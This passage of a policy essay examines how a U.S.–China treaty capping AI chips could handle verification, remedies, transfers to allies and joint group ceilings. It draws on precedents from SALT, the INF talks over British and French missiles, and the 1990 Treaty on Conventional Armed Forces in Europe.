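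Neither side would easily trust the other's technology. Nellis and Martina's *Nvidia Develops Location Verification Tech for AI Chips* reports that Chinese regulators have questioned Nvidia about possible backdoors in its chips. Nvidia denies that there are any. A page from Fudan University in Shanghai warns that American location checks could bring servers hosted in Europe and Asia within reach of American regulators. A treaty could address part of this concern by letting a joint body run the servers. The U.S. House of Representatives' *Draft ANS for Chip Security Act* (2025) lists on-site audits and inventories as alternatives to electronic checks, and a host might find these alternatives easier to accept.

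### Consultation and remedies

Most disputes would begin with a question about an unexplained building or shipment. Under MIRI's draft, a party would have to acknowledge such a question within 36 hours and answer it within five days, compared with ten days under the Chemical Weapons Convention. If the answer did not settle the matter, the council could order more monitoring, make the party give up hardware or call for sanctions. But these decisions seem to need consensus too, so the United States could block a finding against itself.

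The draft also permits "protective actions", including sabotage and military strikes on data centres outside the agreement as a last resort. These are meant for threats to human survival and would make no sense as a remedy for exceeding a cap. China, for example, would be threatening to attack Japan over how an American company accounted for its chips.

A more proportionate remedy would restore the balance. If the United States had access to 11 million chips under a cap of 10 million, it would have to switch off 1 million at home. This is quick, and inspectors can check it at sites they already visit. If Washington refused, China could raise its own cap to 11 million.

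The London Naval Treaty of 1930 had a rule of this kind. If a country not bound by its limits built ships that a party considered a threat to its security, the party could increase its own fleet after giving notice and reasons, and the others could then increase theirs in proportion. Because the party judged the threat for itself, nobody could block the increase, but the party could also exaggerate the threat. For chips, a better compromise would be to require a finding by neutral inspectors but not the accused party's agreement.

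The right to a higher cap has two weaknesses. It might be of little use to China, which could lack the chips to reach the higher cap, especially while American export controls remained in force. Each increase would also leave the world with more chips than the parties had agreed to, so a state that cared about the total would be reluctant to use the right. Switching chips off at home should therefore come before raising the cap.

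A party's last resort is to withdraw from the treaty. Finke (2026), in *International Agreements to Limit Frontier AI*, considers a treaty signed by China and the NATO states, and imagines that an outsider acquires enough chips for a training run at the treaty's limit. He recommends a notice period of four months, compared with six under START I, because the fastest builders have completed a large data centre in about four months and a longer wait might let the outsider catch up.

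International law might also let a party leave a treaty when circumstances change fundamentally, and Finke thinks an outsider's rapid progress could qualify. But this ground applies only to changes the parties did not foresee. A clause on relocation would show that they had foreseen it, so the party that feared relocation would need the treaty itself to provide remedies.

### Why allies might oppose the clause

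NATO governments worried in the 1970s that SALT II would stop them from buying American cruise missiles. A strict clause on chips would affect many more buyers, including hospitals and universities. Allies also have a recent reason to want their own computing power. In 2026 the American government demanded a licence before any foreigner could receive Anthropic's Mythos and Fable models. According to *Sovereign by necessity?* (2026), the company could not sort its users by nationality at short notice, so it switched the models off for everyone, and international access to the more widely used one returned on 1 July. That dispute was about models rather than chips, but a government that had just lost access to the best American AI would not welcome a treaty that let the United States and China limit its hardware as well.

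Washington is also already asking a lot of its partners. The Jerusalem Post reports that the State Department drafted a letter pressing the 35 signatories of an American statement on AI to side against China. It would be awkward for Washington to ask the same governments to accept fewer chips, or Chinese questions about their data centres, for the sake of a deal with China.

A treaty between the United States and China would not bind companies in allied countries, such as ASML in the Netherlands and the memory makers in South Korea. If the clause angered those countries' governments, their companies could supply the items that American companies had to withhold, and the ban would cost American companies business without protecting the cap.

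The illustrative wording is meant to avoid this by limiting what the United States may use while leaving its allies free to buy chips for themselves. The allies would accept records and inspections at larger sites in return for keeping a reliable right to buy American chips. Washington should also show them the text before it shows Beijing, as it did with the SALT II fallback. Some allies would still object to the inspections, and cloud companies might build less in countries where every hourly rental counted against the American cap.

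China might find the same wording too weak, because China would have no right to prevent Japan from buying a million chips for its own purposes. It would only receive a notice and be able to ask questions. If China insisted on limiting the allies' own stocks, the parties would need a joint ceiling, and the allies would have to take part in the negotiations.

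## A joint ceiling for allies as an alternative

A joint ceiling is a single limit on the combined holdings of several allied states. If American and Japanese chips counted towards the same limit, shipping a chip from Oregon to Osaka would leave the total unchanged, so the United States could not make room for more chips by moving some to Japan. Chips that Japan bought for itself would also count, so if it bought a million, the two countries would have room for a million fewer under the limit.

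A joint ceiling requires more from allies than a clause on relocation does, because their own weapons or chips count toward the limit. The Soviet Union tried for years to have the forces of America's allies counted without their agreement, but failed. NATO's members accepted a joint ceiling on tanks and other conventional arms in 1990, but they had negotiated it themselves.

### The Soviet statement of May 1972

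The Interim Agreement, signed on 26 May 1972 along with the ABM Treaty, limited missile submarines for five years. The United States could have up to 44 modern submarines with 710 launchers, and the Soviet Union up to 62 with 950.

Nine days before the signing, Vladimir Semenov made a unilateral statement, which FAS's *Interim Agreement* (1972) reproduces. He said the Soviet Union agreed that the United States and its NATO allies could together have up to 50 modern submarines with 800 launchers, including 41 American submarines with 656. If the allies exceeded the number of submarines they were operating or building on the day of the signing, the Soviet Union would have the right to "a corresponding increase" in its own fleet.

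These figures left the allies nine submarines and 144 launchers, or 16 per submarine. Britain had four such submarines, so Moscow was apparently allowing for five French ones. But the total of 50 was hard to reconcile with the agreement. If the United States had built its permitted 44, Britain and France would have been left with only six. The right to an increase also depended on the allied fleet at signature, not on the total of 50, so Moscow might have claimed it while the West was still below 50.

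Gerard Smith, the chief American negotiator, replied on 24 May that the United States did not accept "the validity of the considerations in that statement". He and Semenov repeated their positions on the day of signature. On the American reading, Semenov's statement therefore gave the Soviet Union no rights, and a 63rd Soviet submarine would have broken the agreement however many submarines Britain and France had built.

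A similar rule for chips would let China raise its cap by the number of chips that America's allies added above an agreed baseline. Unlike the remedy in the illustrative clause, this rule would apply even without a breach. China would not have to prove who was using the chips, and Japan would not have to sign anything. The baseline would have to include chips on order, much as Semenov included submarines under construction.

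The weakness of such a rule is that its allies' decisions would put the United States at a disadvantage. If a Japanese company bought 500,000 chips for its own business, China's cap would rise by 500,000 and the American cap would not change. Washington would then have a reason to talk Tokyo out of the purchase or delay the export licence. If the United States could also raise its cap when China's partners acquired chips, both caps could keep rising without either party having done anything wrong.

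### The dispute over British and French missiles

According to *Preserving the Global Nuclear Order*, the Soviet side in SALT II asked, besides compensation, for a ban on transfers and for British and French weapons to count within the agreed limits. American officials refused because they thought matching Soviet forces against those of the whole alliance would weaken the American deterrent and make allies doubt Washington's protection. Every British missile counted within a shared limit would have meant one fewer American missile, and West Germany relied on the American ones.

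Henry Kissinger privately conceded part of the Soviet argument in a memorandum to President Ford, describing the British and French submarine missiles as "clearly no threat to us but a threat to them" (quoted in *Beyond the Bilateral*, a Moscow study of the dispute; Zubenko, 2025). Leonid Brezhnev had indicated that the British missiles worried him most and that he might overlook the French ones. The Soviets pressed the matter less after the Vladivostok meeting of 1974, but when Brezhnev signed SALT II in 1979, he made clear that the next round would have to include Britain and France.

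The Soviet Union raised the demand again in the talks on medium-range missiles that opened in Geneva in November 1981. Time's *Playing Nuclear Poker* reported that on 21 December 1982 Yuri Andropov, Brezhnev's successor, offered to cut the SS-20s aimed at Western Europe from 250 to about 162, the number of British and French missiles. Britain had 64 of those missiles, which leaves 98 for France. In an intelligence assessment, the CIA (1983) pointed out that the proposal would also keep the new American missiles out of Europe. British and French missiles would have filled the Western quota before the United States had deployed any.

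Washington objected to that. Richard Perle, an assistant secretary of defense, complained that every Soviet proposal would leave the United States with "zero nuclear forces in Europe", according to Time's *Diplomacy*. The day after Andropov's speech, Francis Pym, by then Foreign Secretary, told the Commons that the talks were about parity between the United States and the Soviet Union (Hansard (1982)).

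Britain's fullest answer is in Thatcher's September letter to Andropov (1983). She argued that British missiles were strategic and had no place in talks on medium-range weapons. She described them as a last resort, the minimum needed to deter an attack, and said they amounted to less than 3 per cent of the Soviet strategic missile and bomber force. She said Britain would reconsider its position on arms control if the superpowers cut their strategic arsenals very substantially and Soviet defences did not change significantly.

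The argument about categories was weak, since the Western governments had also refused to count British missiles in SALT, which covered only strategic weapons. The argument about size was better, but it applied only to the strategic balance. Britain's 64 missiles made up two-fifths of Andropov's 162.

France objected to having its forces counted at all. According to the European history archive CVCE, President François Mitterrand saw it as a form of "integration" into NATO's forces, which France had left NATO's military command in 1966 to avoid. Time quotes him as saying, "This Soviet demand is very old. I will remain deaf." Zubenko adds that France and Britain also had a practical reason to object, because both were still modernising small forces and a limit at that stage might have fixed them at a level too low to survive a first strike and retaliate.

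A 1983 Soviet text in United Nations records mocked the idea that British and French missiles were "independent" and so did not count, and challenged the West's right to want the Soviet Union disarmed in the face of them. The missiles could hit Soviet cities, so this objection was hard to answer. Yet in November 1983 the Soviet negotiator, Yuli Kvitsinsky, told Paul Nitze that Moscow would set the issue aside for a time if Washington proposed equal cuts of 572 on each side (Time's *A Soviet Walkout*). Nitze doubted that Washington would present a Soviet proposal as its own, and the talks collapsed that month. Gorbachev later dropped the demand to count the missiles, and in 1987 he told his defence minister that war with Britain or France was "not possible". Zubenko concludes that the issue was probably a bargaining lever, which fits how readily Soviet leaders set it aside. Russia has since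 raised it again, most recently when it suspended New START in 2023.

For chips, Andropov's method would count allied holdings against the leading state:

American allowance = common limit − allies' holdings

If the United States and its allies shared a limit of 10 million standard chips and the allies held 3 million, the United States could hold 7 million. It would then gain nothing by selling chips to an ally and buying replacements. But each Japanese purchase would oblige an American company to switch off chips, and Japan would not have to ask first. Washington could restrain Japan by refusing to sell it chips, as it could have refused to sell Trident missiles to Britain. It would have less influence over an ally that made its own chips, as France made its own missiles.

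### The group ceilings of 1990

Twenty-two states signed the Treaty on Conventional Armed Forces in Europe in Paris on 19 November 1990. In FAS's copy of the text, Article II lists the sixteen members of NATO as one group and the six remaining members of the Warsaw Pact, including the Soviet Union, as the other. Each group could have 20,000 battle tanks between the Atlantic and the Urals, of which 3,500 had to be in storage. The treaty set similar limits for armoured vehicles, artillery, combat aircraft and attack helicopters.

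No single state could have more than 13,300 tanks, about a third of the 40,000 that the two groups could hold together. The negotiators clearly had the Soviet Union in mind, since the cap limited it to two-thirds of its group's quota. Lower regional ceilings stopped either group from massing its whole allowance in central Europe.

Each state also declared its own maximum within the group's limit. It could raise that maximum on 90 days' notice, but if the increase would take the group over its limit, another member had to lower its own maximum first or at the same time. A cut in one member's forces did not by itself give another member the right to increase its own. American tanks stationed in West Germany counted toward the American maximum, not the German one.

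NATO's members used this freedom on a large scale. The United States, Germany, the Netherlands and Italy had modern equipment above their declared levels, while other allies had older models. Under a programme called cascading, the four passed 2,450 tanks, 1,274 armoured vehicles and 482 artillery pieces to their allies, according to a Pentagon table in FAS's account of the reductions. The United States gave 1,994 of the tanks, nearly half of them to Turkey. Recipients took on the duty to reduce along with the equipment, so they had to dispose of a matching number of their own weapons.

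The transferred tanks were equal to about 12 per cent of NATO's ceiling. Each delivery would have violated the Soviet transfer ban of 1975 if that ban had covered tanks, but the group ceiling gave the Soviet Union and its successors no reason to object to the numbers. They could have objected to the quality, because the alliance's average tank improved. The Turkish think tank SETA (2024) likewise criticizes the whole treaty for limiting the number of weapons but not how lethal each one was. A chip ceiling measured in standard chips would avoid most of that problem.

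The transfers could still worry people inside the group, since three-quarters of the tanks went to Greece and Turkey, which were rivals as well as allies. When a member of the House of Lords asked in 1993 what limits applied to such deliveries, the minister cited the treaty's ceilings (Hansard 1993).

### A worked example for chips

Suppose the United States, Japan and Britain form one group, China and its partners form another, and each group may hold 15 million standard chips (an invented figure). Chips count towards their owner's country. Following the 1990 model, no single state may hold more than 10 million, a third of the two groups' combined limit.

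| Millions of standard chips | United States | Japan | Britain | Group total | Result |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| At signature | 10 | 3 | 2 | 15 | Within the ceiling |
| American companies sell 3 million to Japan and do not replace them | 7 | 6 | 2 | 15 | Within the ceiling |
| They sell 3 million and replace them | 10 | 6 | 2 | 18 | 3 million over |
| They sell 3 million and replace them, and Japan scraps older chips worth 3 million | 10 | 3 | 2 | 15 | Within the ceiling |

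The third row resembles the earlier case of state A and its ally C, but here the refill puts the whole group over its limit, so China does not need to ask whether the sale was genuine or why the companies made it. The last row shows cascading with chips.

Renting is harder to address. In the second row, American companies could rent all 6 million of Japan's chips and compute on 13 million without changing any of the official totals. China might not mind, because it had already accepted a total of 15 million for the other side. If China was worried about one huge American project, the limit on a single state would have to count chips by user.

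The 1990 treaty also shows why the ceiling should cover chips wherever they are. It applied only to Europe up to the Urals, and SETA reports that parties moved weapons to exempt regions. Bringing a tank back from beyond the Urals takes time, but an American company could use its chips in Brazil the same day. The treaty let other states withdraw if a build-up it did not cover posed "an obvious threat to the balance of forces".

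A joint ceiling would be easier to inspect than a clause between two rivals. Under the treaty, members of both groups had to accept inspectors on their European territory, so nobody needed a separate agreement with each host. Each state had to accept only a set number of visits, so the treaty barred allies from inspecting each other to use up that number and evade verification.

### Who belongs to which group

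In 1990 the negotiators could copy the membership lists of two existing alliances, but the countries that host AI chips don't divide as neatly into two groups. Malaysia, for example, has data centres that serve both American and Chinese companies. If it joined the American group, chips that ByteDance rented there could use up that group's quota. If it stayed out and its chips went uncounted, both groups could place chips there that exceeded their quotas. The better solution is to leave such hosts outside both groups and count the chips they rent out towards the quota of the user's group, though chips used by a Malaysian company that worked closely with one side would still go uncounted.

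China's shortage of allies is a more serious obstacle. The Soviet Union had five partners to fill the rest of its group's quota. If China's partners had very few chips, the 10 million limit for a single state would leave its group far below its quota of 15 million, and Beijing would be accepting permanent inferiority. If China could hold all 15 million itself, the United States would be limited to 10 million and would have to rely on Japan and Britain for the rest. American officials rejected that kind of bargain in SALT II.

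The groups can also change after a treaty sets their limits. The Warsaw Pact dissolved in 1991, before the treaty had even entered into force. The treaty provided for an emergency conference if a state wanted to change groups, but it had no rule for what would happen to that state's quota. In 1999 Poland, Hungary and the Czech Republic joined NATO while the treaty still listed them on the other side. Later that year the parties signed an adapted version that replaced the group limits with national ones, but only Belarus, Kazakhstan, Russia and Ukraine ratified it. Russia also worried that the three Baltic states, which were outside the treaty, could host NATO troops near its border, according to RFE/RL. Russia suspended its participation in 2007 and withdrew in 2023, after which NATO's members suspended theirs (NTI).

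### Who divides the quota

The 1990 treaty left each group to divide its allowance among its members. NATO managed this fairly easily, partly because the Cold War was ending and its richest members had more tanks than they needed. The United States declared a maximum of 4,006 tanks, a fifth of the group's ceiling. Governments also owned the tanks, whereas they would have to pass chip quotas on to competing companies, almost all of which want more chips.

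The Soviet successor states had a harder time. They divided the Soviet share in an agreement signed at Tashkent on 15 May 1992 (RFE/RL 2023). FAS reports that in the mid-1990s Armenia still had 65 more armoured vehicles than the agreement allowed and Azerbaijan 615 more, although the former Soviet states together were below their ceilings. The two countries had just fought a war with each other, so the group's compliance mattered little to either. A Japanese company that overshot its quota would pose a smaller danger, but the United States would have to choose between disciplining an ally and giving up chips of its own.

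### Why a middle power would agree

Britain and France refused even to let the superpowers count their missiles, but both signed the 1990 treaty, which limited their own tanks directly. They had helped negotiate it, chosen their national levels with their allies and obtained large Soviet reductions in return. The treaty also barred any state from stationing forces on another's territory without the host's consent.

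A chip ceiling agreed on by only the United States and China would offer Japan none of this. Japan would need to take part in the talks and get a share of the quota that the United States could not later take back. It would probably also want a guaranteed supply of chips up to that share, since a right to hold 3 million chips is of little use if American export rules keep Japan from buying them.

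Timing would matter as well. Thatcher offered to reconsider once the superpowers had cut their arsenals very substantially, when a British force of the same size would have been larger relative to theirs. The two leading AI powers, by contrast, are still adding chips. A country that has only begun to build data centres would be in the position of France in the 1970s, which had a small nuclear force and planned a larger one. A quota based on current holdings would keep that country from expanding.
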